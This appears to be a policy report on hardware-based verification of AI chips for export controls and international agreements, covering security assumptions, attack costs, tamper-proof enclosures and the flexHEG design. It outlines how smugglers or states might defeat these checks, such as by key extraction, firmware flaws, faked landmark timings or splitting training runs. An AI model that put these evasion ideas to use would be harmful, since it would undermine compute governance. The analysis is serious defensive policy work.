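Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to test AI verification equipment against attacks. Lucid would build the equipment and fix any faults, while a government-funded institute would control the attacks, including attempts to fake attestation and tamper with the hardware. Lucid would not see the test plan beforehand. One target is to detect when someone moves GPUs without permission. The agreed rules call for publishing the results even if the system fails.

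## The security assumptions, one by one

A dishonest chip holder can defeat a location check or an operating licence by breaking just one of the assumptions it depends on, and will look for the easiest one to break. For example, if a smuggler has copied a chip's device key, honest landmarks will accurately time replies from the wrong machine.

The table lists seven assumptions. Its last column uses Aarne, Fist and Withers's distinction between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The ratings are rough because hardly any of these assumptions have been publicly tested against an AI chip owner who wanted to cheat.

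| Assumption | What fails if it is false | Against whom it is reasonable today |
|---|---|---|
| The device key stays secret | Proof of identity, and with it attestation and location checks | Minimally adversarial holders; uncertain against covert ones |
| The firmware is genuine and current | Attestation, usage meters and firmware licences | Minimally adversarial holders, and covert ones until they find a usable flaw |
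| Nobody can forge a signature | Every feature | Commercial cheats; uncertain against governments |
| Tampering leaves a trace | Inspections of the hardware | Unproven for AI chips |
| The landmarks and the registry are honest | Location checks and records of ownership | Most cheats, if several independent parties run them |
| Silence has consequences | Attestation and location checks | Holders who need more chips |
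| Breaking one chip doesn't break the rest | Any feature, on thousands of chips at once | Unproven |

For location checks, Brass and Aarne consider basic security enough against a large American technology company. They want "exceptionally secure" hardware or software against shell companies and firms with close ties to hostile governments, and provably secure hardware or software against an intelligence agency. Nobody has shown that any AI chip on sale meets the last standard.

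### What Nvidia designed its chips to resist

Nertney and Mandakolathur list the threats that Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which provides attestation on the H100, is meant to protect against. They include software attacks, basic physical attacks, attacks on the cryptography, and attempts to return to older software or replay old data. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service (stopping the machine from working or communicating).

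A basic physical attack here means attaching a device to the connections around the GPU to read the data passing through them. The chip encrypts its traffic to and from the main processor and rejects messages that someone has altered or sent twice. It also switches off a common debugging connection and gives the server's maintenance processor only general information about the card's health. One gap is that data travels unencrypted between the GPUs on servers with eight Hopper chips. Blackwell chips encrypt that traffic too.

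Tee and Happel conclude from the white paper that Nvidia did not design the system to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access.

The exclusions make sense for the customers Nvidia had in mind. A bank that rents an H100 mainly fears that the cloud company's software will read its data, and it can switch providers if the machine stops responding. But an exporter checking on a buyer has to worry that the buyer will take the chip to a laboratory or unplug its network cable, and Nvidia does not claim that its design protects against either.

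Bellemare describes how some blockchain projects deal with the same gap by accepting only machines that a cloud provider runs, and trusting the provider to keep physical attackers out. An exporter could trust a large, reputable cloud company in the same way, but not when the company guarding the chips is under suspicion.

### The device key stays secret

Someone who has copied a device key can answer location checks from an ordinary computer. They may also be able to sign a report that the chip is running approved firmware when it isn't. An operating licence is less exposed to this kind of theft, because the chip needs only the regulator's public key to check it.

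The published evidence gives little reason to assume that a chip's key is safe from a well-equipped holder of the chip. Nvidia stores the H100's key in fuses, and Bellemare warns that attackers can recover secrets from fuses by imaging them. Vendors of commercial trusted execution environments generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Some phone makers have tried to build environments that resist these attacks, but researchers have broken those as well.

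Physical attacks require possession of the device, and the more advanced ones also need specialised laboratory equipment. A smuggler would have the device and could pay for the equipment. Most makers of server chips exclude physical attacks from their security commitments, so they haven't promised to fix the weaknesses these attacks exploit. Tee and Happel cite laboratory studies from 2021 and 2023 to show that keys can be extracted, but they don't report that anyone has extracted one from an Nvidia data-centre chip.

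It is unclear whether the attack is becoming easier. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that the equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper and more widely available. But chips now have smaller features and more layers of wiring, which make a particular secret harder to find.

A smuggler also needs the chip to still work after the key is extracted, because proving the location of a ruined H100 is of no use. What matters to an exporter is therefore the cost of extracting a key without damaging the chip, multiplied by the number of chips. Bellemare argues that designers need precise estimates of attack costs so they can build incentives around them, but Tee and Happel give no such estimate for the H100.

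One defence is to avoid storing the key. A circuit called a physically unclonable function measures tiny manufacturing differences in the chip and recreates the same key from them at each start, so an attacker can't read the key from memory while the power is off. Small internet-connected devices already use such circuits commercially. Bellemare considers them promising but surveys attacks on them and calls for more research into their limits. The fingerprints that Tee and Happel tested use similar differences but don't produce a key.

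The maker can also revoke a stolen key's certificate, after which verifiers will reject anything signed with that key. But the maker first has to learn about the theft. It could detect the theft if two machines used the same key in distant places at the same time, so a careful smuggler would connect only the stand-in. Revocation also doesn't stop the smuggled chip from computing. If a factory leak exposed a whole batch of keys, revoking them all would leave every honest owner of a chip with one of those keys unable to pass a check.

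### The firmware is genuine and current

Replacement firmware could report false measurements, stop a usage meter or skip a licence check. Nvidia's chips refuse to run firmware without the company's signature, and its list of threats includes attempts to reinstall an older version. These defences work only if Nvidia keeps its signing key safe and there is no serious flaw in the start-up code, which Nvidia can't correct in chips it has already sold.

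Genuine firmware can also have bugs. Attestation identifies the firmware that the chip loaded, so the chip's holder could exploit a bug in the current version without replacing it, and the measurements would still match.

Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time, even in ordinary processors. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses that let an attacker read off-limits data just by running a program on the machine. Processor makers and software companies released updates, and the makers changed later designs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* attributes these weaknesses to interactions between different layers of a computer, so testing each layer separately may not be enough.

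Nvidia's system is harder for outside researchers to examine because much of it is closed. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Gu and colleagues, states that the researchers reported all their security findings to Nvidia's product security team. This gives Nvidia a chance to fix problems, but only on chips whose holders install the update.

An exporter can reject reports from outdated firmware. An operating licence can also force the holder to update, which the CNAS working paper lists as one of the main benefits of licensing. Forced updates don't work on a holder who has already used a flaw to bypass the licence check.

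Designers can make fewer mistakes by keeping the security-critical part small and proving mathematically that it behaves as intended. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes this as worthwhile for the most important software but probably infeasible for every component. Firmware protection should therefore deter a company that won't pay for an attack, but a covert opponent can buy a few chips, search for a flaw in private, and use it on all the others.

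### Nobody can forge a signature

Digital signatures protect certificates, firmware, attestation reports and licences. If an attacker could work out Nvidia's secret key from its public key, they could invent chips that appear genuine or sign their own firmware. With a regulator's secret key, they could issue themselves unlimited licences. Even a perfect enclosure would not prevent these attacks, because none of them requires touching a chip.

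Until recently, a designer could treat this as the safest of the seven assumptions. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there.

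According to the statement, the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. They also don't affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics that should withstand quantum computers. The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether the signatures on AI chips are affected. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

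A chip maker can't move so quickly. It may be able to update later firmware, but the first signature check is in permanent code that can't change for as long as the chip works. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) lists firmware signing and hardware roots of trust among the agency's top priorities. The agency was addressing operators of US national security systems, but an exported AI chip has the same parts, and nobody can recall it from an unwilling holder.

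Newer cryptography can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack takes a few hours on a weaker version of HAWK. Anyone can check the attack by running the code to see whether it recovers keys and signs real messages. The researchers also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that encrypts the H100's traffic. Neither result affects systems in use.

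Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the ability to change algorithms matters more than confidence in any one of them. For the parts of a chip that nobody can change, a designer could require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. Checking a second signature would take more space on the chip, particularly in Petrie's design with thousands of locks, where signature checking already takes up most of each lock.

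A commercial smuggler probably can't forge these signatures today. But it would be unwise to assume that no government will be able to forge them during a chip's lifetime, because, according to the joint statement, laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

### Tampering leaves a trace

A holder who opens and recloses a chip without leaving a mark can pass an inspection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes tamper-evident, tamper-resistant and tamper-proof hardware. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some relevant attackers but not all. A tamper-respondent device reacts to an intrusion, for instance by deleting its keys.

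An enclosure could detect an intrusion through a break in a mesh of fine wires around the chip. It could also use sensors that measure the electrical properties of the case, or that send radio waves through the inside and detect changes in the reflections. After an alarm, the device could erase the key it needs to start or permanently disable itself. Some commercial security modules, which banks and other companies use to store keys, already erase their secrets when they detect an intrusion.

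Tamper sensors need power, so a battery would have to keep them running from the factory onwards. Without one, a thief could wait until the chip was in transit and tamper with it undetected. Another design avoids the battery by deriving the device's cryptographic key from small physical irregularities in its enclosure. Drilling through the enclosure changes those irregularities, so the device can't recreate the key when it is next switched on.

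AI chips are difficult to enclose because they draw hundreds of watts, so heat has to escape, and because technicians need to replace failed parts. Much of the research on tampering concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices. The paper recommends testing existing protections on AI hardware, or on reprogrammable chips if the makers won't cooperate.

False alarms would be another cost. Suppose an enclosure wrongly detected an intrusion once in 100 years of use. A data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 100 false alarms a year. If each alarm destroyed a chip worth $50,000, roughly the price per H100 in the Malaysian order, the loss would be $5 million a year. Deleting a replaceable key would be cheaper, but somebody trustworthy would have to install the new one.

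Physical protection also has to cover the connections between parts. Reports in November 2023 described assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. If the business is profitable enough, people will take hardware apart on an industrial scale. Makers could pair components, so that each part checks the identity of the others and does not work in a new combination.

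A mark on an enclosure is useful only if somebody checks it, but an inspector doesn't need to examine every chip. If a company has tampered with 1 percent of a large stock, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those chips. If it has tampered with 10 percent, a sample of 29 gives the same chance. The inspector has to choose the sample from the chip registry, because a company that chose the sample would present only untouched chips.

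Inspection findings also go out of date. Finding intact seals on the chips in the Malaysian data centre would not have revealed the plan to ship them to China, so a visit must be followed by location checks or further visits. An openly adversarial government could refuse both.

### The landmarks and the registry are honest

A delay-based check assumes that the landmark server is where the verifier thinks it is and that its clock is accurate. If someone made the clock understate a round trip by 10 milliseconds, the radius of the calculated circle would shrink by 1,000 km, and a chip in China could appear to be outside the country.

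*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also considers attackers who flood a landmark with traffic, interfere with its calibration or cooperate with an internet provider. Flooding would mostly hurt honest owners, whose chips could no longer reply quickly to the nearest landmark. False timings are more useful to a smuggler because they can let a chip pass the location check when it should fail.

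As a defence, the paper proposes using many well-protected landmarks and repeating the measurements. Extra landmarks don't help if a chip can pass with one fast reply, because a single corrupted landmark could then clear a smuggled chip. The verifier could instead require fast replies from two landmarks under separate control, though honest owners in remote places would fail more often. Landmarks can also time signals to each other, which would expose a clock whose timings didn't match the known distances.

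Brass and Aarne point out that the assumed cheat in most of the existing research is a cloud company that moves customers' data abroad to save money, in breach of a contract or the law. Such a company has little reason to attack a landmark, but a smuggler with a billion dollars' worth of chips might find it worthwhile to bribe someone who runs one.

The chip registry needs protection too. A typical entry would give a chip's identifier, the company that bought it and the place where it should be. A corrupt official could delete an entry so that nobody would notice the chip was missing, or change the location to match a false claim. Replacing the chip's public key in the registry would be worse, because an ordinary computer with the matching secret key could then pass as the chip. Verifiers can prevent this by checking the maker's certificate as well as the registry. Giving copies of each change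 to the maker, the exporter and the regulator would make it harder to delete an entry secretly.

Brass and Aarne expect that a central registry and location checks would make large-scale deception impractical for most cheats other than governments. They compare location checks with the registers that let mobile networks refuse service to stolen phones. But unlike a stolen phone, which is of little use without a network, an AI chip can train a model without an outside connection. A registry can show that such a chip is missing, but somebody still has to act on that.

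### Silence has consequences

The simplest way for a smuggler to avoid a bad result is not to respond. An attestation or location scheme that records a missing response as "no result" would therefore catch only smugglers who chose to respond.

A regulator could treat silence like a slow reply and assume the worst until the holder provides other evidence. Brass and Aarne suggest looking for chips that have never reported, chips that have stopped reporting, and chips whose usual delay has suddenly changed. A sudden change in delay may only mean that the data centre has a new internet connection, so it justifies questioning the holder but not imposing a penalty.

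Legitimately held chips also stop responding to checks. They break, spend months in storage or work in data centres that stay off the internet for security. If a holder can end the checks by declaring a chip broken, smugglers will falsely report many breakdowns. The exporter could ask for the broken chip back or send an inspector to see it. For an isolated data centre, regular visits could replace the remote checks.

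The possible penalties include an investigation, slower connections between chips and a complete shutdown. Unlike an investigation, the last two require changes to the chip. Under an operating licence, the shutdown would be automatic.

Without a licence, the threat depends on what the holder has to lose. A cloud company that wants next year's chips will probably answer the exporter's questions, but the people behind the Malaysian shell company could have abandoned it as soon as the chips reached China. For a buyer like that, a rule about silence would mainly help investigators find the broker and refuse the next order, but it would not recover the chips already delivered.

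### Breaking one chip doesn't break the rest

The cost of an attack has two parts. Some of the work has to happen only once, such as finding a flaw and writing a program to exploit it. Other work has to happen again on every chip. If *F* is the one-time cost, *c* is the cost of the work on each chip and *n* is the number of chips, the average cost is:

cost per chip = *F*/*n* + *c*

Suppose a group spends $10 million on finding a flaw that it can exploit on any chip for almost nothing. Spread over 10,000 chips, the cost is $1,000 a chip, or 2 percent of the $50,000 that each H100 cost in the Malaysian order. A second defence might also require the group to do $20,000 of laboratory work on each chip.

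| Defence, with invented costs | 100 chips | 2,400 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million once, then nothing | $100,000 each | $4,167 each | $1,000 each |
| $10 million once, then $20,000 a chip | $120,000 each | $24,167 each | $21,000 each |

Both defences would stop someone with 100 chips, because the attack would cost more than the hardware. For someone with 10,000 chips, only the second would add much to the cost of smuggling. Large smuggling operations matter most for export controls, so a design that makes the attacker repeat the work on each chip is more useful than one that is only hard to break the first time.

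Damage to the chips also adds to the cost. If an enclosure destroyed half of the chips during the attack, a smuggler would have to buy two H100s for each one that still worked, which adds another $50,000. The enclosure could therefore make smuggling unprofitable without stopping every attempt. A government that wanted the chips for military use might pay anyway.

Unique device keys help limit the damage from a stolen key to one chip, provided that verifiers check the registry. If a verifier accepted any genuine Nvidia key, thousands of machines could send it reports using the same stolen key. If each registered chip has to answer with its own key, the thief needs a new key for every chip. A compromise of anything that all the chips share is more dangerous, including the maker's signing key, the firmware and the circuit design.

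Makers can also vary the design. If 10,000 chips came in four equally common versions, and finding a flaw in each version cost $10 million, unlocking all the chips would cost $40 million, or $4,000 a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests putting key parts in reprogrammable circuits to make such variation easier. The paper also says that replacing chips every two or three years should limit the damage, because a new generation can correct the flaws of the last one and force attackers to start again. But attackers can keep using the old chips and study them for as long as they like.

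Rewards for reporting flaws are meant to help the chipmaker learn of them before a smuggler does. Aarne, Fist and Withers want the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to run the reward programme. A reward could hardly match what a flaw is worth to a smuggler. If unlocking a chip added $5,000 to its resale value, a flaw that worked on 10,000 chips would be worth up to $50 million. But many researchers would never sell to a smuggler, and a moderate reward could pay for months of work that they could not otherwise afford.

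The maker also has to be able to fix any flaws found. It can correct a firmware flaw with an update, but a flaw in the permanent circuits will remain in every chip already sold, and publishing the details would help the people who have those chips exploit it. The maker could then correct the flaw only in the next generation, and the exporter would have to rely on inspections for the chips already abroad.

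## Designs for agreements between rival states

When the United States controls exports of Nvidia chips, it can trust the maker and worry only about the buyer. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying. If the chips were Nvidia's, China, whose officials have questioned whether they contain hidden functions, would fear that they could spy on it or shut down on an American order. The United States would fear that Chinese engineers had tampered with them. If the chips were Chinese, American inspectors would have to rely on reports from hardware whose designer might take orders from Beijing.

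In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Mauricio Baker and colleagues consider a case in which a chip's designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user all help their government deceive the verifier. Many of the security experts the team interviewed said this differed from the threats they usually study.

Hidden weaknesses are hard to rule out even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think such a weakness could be even harder to spot in a physical enclosure, because the science of physical defences is less mature than cryptography. A state that helped design the enclosure could leave a flaw that only its own engineers knew how to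 use.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, for this situation. They published an interim version in 2024 and a longer one, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, in 2025. The design puts an AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor watches the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip, checks them against agreed rules and signs a statement of the result. Because this processor is far simpler than an AI chip, its makers could publish the whole design for both governments to examine without revealing Nvidia's trade secrets.

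In Dalrymple's original idea, the device would enforce the rules by itself without reporting to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The four researchers came to think this was infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect malicious intent in a calculation, and nobody could justify so much trust in a device without a long record of use. Early devices would therefore need physical inspections, and inspectors would need a registry of the devices' locations. The 2025 version also allows for devices that verify claims without enforcing rules.

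*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a strong version called an interlock, in which all data must pass through the guarantee processor to reach the AI chip. The guarantee processor can then monitor the chip without trusting anything inside it. It can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, making it clear which chips are working together.

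An interlock closer to the AI chip can monitor more of its data traffic but has to work faster. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 over the connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take computing power equal to about 11, 3 and 0.5 percent of the H100's own. They favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which handles traffic between servers and often already has encryption hardware.

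Data that chips exchange directly within a server or rack doesn't pass through a network card. The card can read the AI chip's memory, but what it reads passes through other parts on the way, and a sophisticated state might be able to falsify it. Nvidia's confidential computing mode also blocks outside devices from reading that memory, so Nvidia might have to change this mode, which currently protects customers' secrets.

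To bind a government that openly breaks the agreement, the enclosure has to disable the AI chip before anyone can remove the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest a surge of stored electricity, tiny one-way switches throughout the chip, or a material that burns through it. A state that feared a hidden off-switch would have good reason to object to any of these. Their design therefore keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

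Sealed hardware is also hard to repair. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and it attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware. An enclosure around a whole rack could include spare chips, but a single break-in would then give an attacker access to every chip inside.

Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest US security rating for tamper-responsive devices, and they found no public record of anyone breaking them. They still conclude that governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. The proposal therefore depends on protection that its designers don't think exists yet.

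### Who may change the rules

The guarantee processor accepts a new rule only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it. This is like a licence that needs several regulators' signatures, except that the rule applies to every device. A complete software update might need more signatures than a small change to a limit. An update could also change who must approve later updates.

As with an operating licence, the guarantee processor could make holders install new rules by stopping the AI chip unless the processor received an update, for example every three months. But if both the United States and China had to sign each update, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. Its own chips would stop too if they followed the same rules, but it might have more chips outside the system.

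A permanent set of minimum rights would reduce this danger. Chips could always run in small groups, for instance, or run models that both sides had approved. These rights would have to be irrevocable, so neither government could force a correction if someone found a loophole in them.

Devices that only verify give neither government a new way to disable chips. A state could also voluntarily lock its own chips into a rule for a fixed period and prove to its rival that it had done so. The state would decide whether to renew the commitment, and its rival would get some warning if the state let it lapse.

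### Proving that a training run stayed under a limit

Suppose the two governments set a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training any one model. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> a second at most, so 10,000 of them would take about four months at full speed. No single chip can tell how large the whole run is. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processors keep a shared count:

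1. The operator turns each AI chip off and on again, which clears any data left from earlier work.
2. Each guarantee processor creates a new session number and starts counting its chip's operations from zero.
3. When a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip whose work could have influenced that data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving processor copies any new entries into its own log. If it already has an entry for a chip, it keeps the higher count.
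5. When the finished model leaves the system, a guarantee processor adds up the counts and signs a certificate that the total is below 10<sup>26</sup>. The certificate doesn't have to give the exact total or any details of the model.

Listing each chip separately in the log prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

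An operator could try to cheat by stopping at the limit, saving the half-trained model and disguising it as training data for a new run. The guarantee processors would therefore record a hash of all data that came in from outside. An auditor could confirm that they had inspected the data matching that hash, or the rules could require the hash to be on record for three months before the data was used. With that wait, ten runs joined end to end would take more than two years.

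The certificate covers only one model, so a state has to account for the rest of its computing power to show that it hasn't trained a larger model elsewhere. The guarantee processors could sign receipts for all other work and for idle time, and the total should match the capacity of the state's data centres. This works only if the other side knows about all the chips, so Aarne and Petrie also want registers of chip factories, powerful AI chips and data centres.

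An operator could still get around the limit by training several models separately and combining them into one system, or by continuing to train a finished model on chips without guarantee processors. The designers think such methods are unlikely to help a cheat more than a tenfold increase in computing power would. The governments would have to set the limit low enough to allow for that.

### Building hardware that neither side has to trust

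Each government could check a guarantee processor for hidden functions by taking random samples apart, photographing the circuits layer by layer and comparing the photographs with the published design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by examining different layers on different copies in parallel.

A match shows that the factory followed the design, but not that the design is safe. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that engineers from both sides design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another, so an unexplained choice would be a reason for suspicion.

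If the two sides couldn't work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain one of each and would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden function in one processor could not approve forbidden work on its own, but it could disable the device by producing a different output. Petrie and Aarne describe a majority vote among three processors, which would solve this problem if the rivals could agree on who should make the third.

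Each side could also build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it a reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie advise against doing the same with guarantee processors, because the builder could hide an off-switch in them. They expect duplicate parts to raise costs, perhaps from 5 to 10 percent of the system's price, but don't think this would rule out the design.

### How long it would take

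Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Their estimates show that new AI chips couldn't meet that date. Adding the features to all the leading designs might take one to four years, and the older chips would remain useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the report came out, the change would be complete between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

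Adding hardware to existing chips would be faster. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years. Companies would then have to install it.

| Method | Estimated time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
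| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could begin immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tamper-evident protection for existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| One version of flexHEG, designed and tested | Less than 2 years, plus installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| FlexHEG on existing chips, through firmware or added parts | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Petrie and Aarne |
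| FlexHEG built into new AI chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | Petrie and Aarne |

Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the separate parts of a retrofit project add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining those parts into a working system. They put the budget at $10 million to $100 million. By comparison, Baker and colleagues report that funders granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024. One early prototype measures a chip's power use.

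A retrofit would also need help from data centre operators. Large cloud companies have their own network cards and ways of connecting servers, which would be expensive to replace. The designers' estimate of two to four years assumes that this goes smoothly.

Scher and Thiergart think that most verification methods need years of research but that governments could often use physical access instead. For example, inspectors could enforce a limit like the fixed set by checking the cabling rather than relying on the chips. A group of 128 chips could have an external link that is too slow for a large training run but fast enough to answer users' questions, since text requires little data. The inspectors would need to see the cables but not the operator's code.

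### The case against relying on the chip

Baker and colleagues list six challenges, which they describe as severe and unsolved, for security features built into AI chips. The first is the industry's mixed security record. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' protections, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant technologies. But some products have improved. Publicly known methods for unlocking an iPhone now work only if its owner hasn't updated it for several years.

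They also criticise how companies develop chips. Intel's own staff found all 21 of its hardware vulnerabilities in 2024, which may mean that few outsiders were looking, and Nvidia had no programme to reward people who reported flaws. The experts they interviewed often recommended a part of the chip dedicated solely to security, which they say Nvidia's AI chips lack. Nvidia does use a separate processor to check firmware at start-up, and Petrie and Aarne report that the company appears to have mathematically proved some of its security code correct. These measures address part of the criticism, but they don't help a government that distrusts Nvidia itself.

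More careful companies would still face the other four challenges. Security can slow a chip down or delay its release, so a maker has a commercial reason to compromise on it. The verifier may not trust the designer or the factory. The holder controls the building and the network, although cameras could make physical attacks harder to hide. Flaws in the circuits are permanent, so a serious one could mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

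Baker and colleagues classify flexHEG as an off-chip device, so their harshest criticism doesn't apply to it directly. A separate device can be simple, come from a trusted supplier and be designed to prioritise security over speed. But they doubt that anyone can yet interpret what it records. Recording all the traffic through a network card, at 100 gigabytes a second, would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so the device would have to sample the data or analyse it immediately. Working out from those records whether a cluster ran only the declared program remains an unsolved problem.

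They therefore propose six layers of verification, each intended to be able to catch a violation on its own. Only one layer depends on security features in the AI chips.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the AI chip | The chip signs records of its own work | The verifier may not trust the chip |
| Network taps, including flexHEG | Data passing between chips doesn't match the declared work | Nobody has solved the analysis |
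| Physical sensors | Power use doesn't match the declared work, which trusted computers partly repeat | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports a violation | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal a secret project | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

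The last three layers depend on how many people know about a project. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper listed 1,254. A secret project would probably involve fewer people, especially as AI systems take over more of the programming and research.

Layers of verification help most if a cheating state has to defeat each one in a different way. If three layers each missed half of all violations, and failed independently, together they would miss one in eight. But a government that hid a small data centre and staffed it with trusted officers might evade several layers at once.

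Verification also has to protect secrets. Human auditors can investigate anything suspicious, but they may remember what they see. Baker and colleagues cite a proposal by Harack and colleagues at Oxford (2025) to physically isolate volunteer auditors. If both governments trusted it, an AI auditor could do the same work and have its memory wiped afterwards.

### The tests that would settle the disagreement

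Both groups expect governments to need inspections and other checks in addition to hardware. The flexHEG designers are more hopeful about enforcement. They are confident that some version is technically feasible and want the option of chips that refuse forbidden work even after a government abandons the agreement. Baker and colleagues see major technical obstacles to this and a serious risk that someone would misuse the power to block work. They put more weight on detecting violations by several routes.

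Detecting cheating early may be enough to sustain an agreement. The flexHEG designers used a simple model to estimate when two rivals would keep one. In the model, the agreement can hold if cheating gives a state no more than a 75 percent chance of winning the AI race, uncontrolled development carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. If losing is worth nothing, cheating at those values is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about the same as keeping the agreement. At the same risk of catastrophe, a state that considered winning three times as good as the existing balance would cheat unless its chance of winning was below about 37 percent. The agreement would then need earlier detection, or enforcement that stops the cheating.

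A government laboratory could test the enclosure by trying to open one around a working AI server, with realistic cooling and repairs. It would measure the cost of the attack per chip that still worked afterwards without its guarantee processor. If that cost was small compared with the price of a chip, the enclosure could at best reveal tampering, and the treaty would have to rely on inspectors detecting it.

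To test the network card, one team could hide a banned training run among ordinary work on a large cluster, and another could try to find it using only the card's records. The organisers would have to count false accusations as well as missed violations, and let the first team change its methods after each round. If the second team kept finding the run, that would answer Baker and colleagues' main doubt about flexHEG.

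Testing whether hidden functions can be detected needs a different exercise. One side could hide a flaw in a guarantee processor, tell its rival that the flaw exists, and hand over the full design and some finished chips. If the rival's engineers couldn't find the flaw, neither government would have much reason to trust a processor that the other had built alone.

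## Features already in use and inspection records

FlexHEG is still mostly a design, but phones and computers have for years had simpler features that check or restrict what their owners do. Nvidia has software that reports where its data-centre chips are, and it plans to require some foreign customers to run it. How far experience with these features applies to smuggled chips depends on who wants to cheat, whether they have the device, and how much they could gain.

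### Phones, games and Google's servers

Aarne, Fist and Withers point to three features already in use: the iPhone's app checks, Google's remote checks on its own servers, and the trusted platform module. The module is a small security chip that can report which software a computer started with, and many online games use it to make cheating harder.

Brass and Aarne also cite the registers of stolen phones. Each phone sends its own identification number when it connects to a network, and the network refuses the connection if that number is on a register.

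| Feature | Who might cheat | Do they have the device? | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone app checks | The owner, or someone spreading harmful software | The owner does | Unauthorised apps, or the owner's data |
| Google's server checks | Hackers, or a dishonest employee or supplier | Rarely, and not for long | Data belonging to Google or its customers |
| Security chips in online games | The player | Yes | Wins, and sometimes prize money |
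| Stolen-phone registers | A thief, or whoever buys the phone | Yes | The value of one phone |
| Location checks on exported AI chips | A smuggler | Yes | The use or resale of thousands of chips, at about $50,000 each |

Google's checks are the least like export enforcement, because Google owns the servers and wants the checks to work. If a chip's response looks suspicious, an employee can go and remove the chip. An American exporter can't do that in a Malaysian data centre whose operator may be evading the export controls.

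In online games, as in chip smuggling, the likely cheat is the owner of the hardware. But a game company can tolerate a few cheats and can ban those it catches from its servers, whereas a smuggled H100 keeps working without anything from Nvidia.

Brass and Aarne describe the phone registers as a kind of remote attestation. However, a phone sends only a number, whereas an AI chip would send a signature, so a thief can evade a register by changing that number. A thief can also sell the phone in a country whose networks don't use the register. A registry of AI chips would have the same gap in China.

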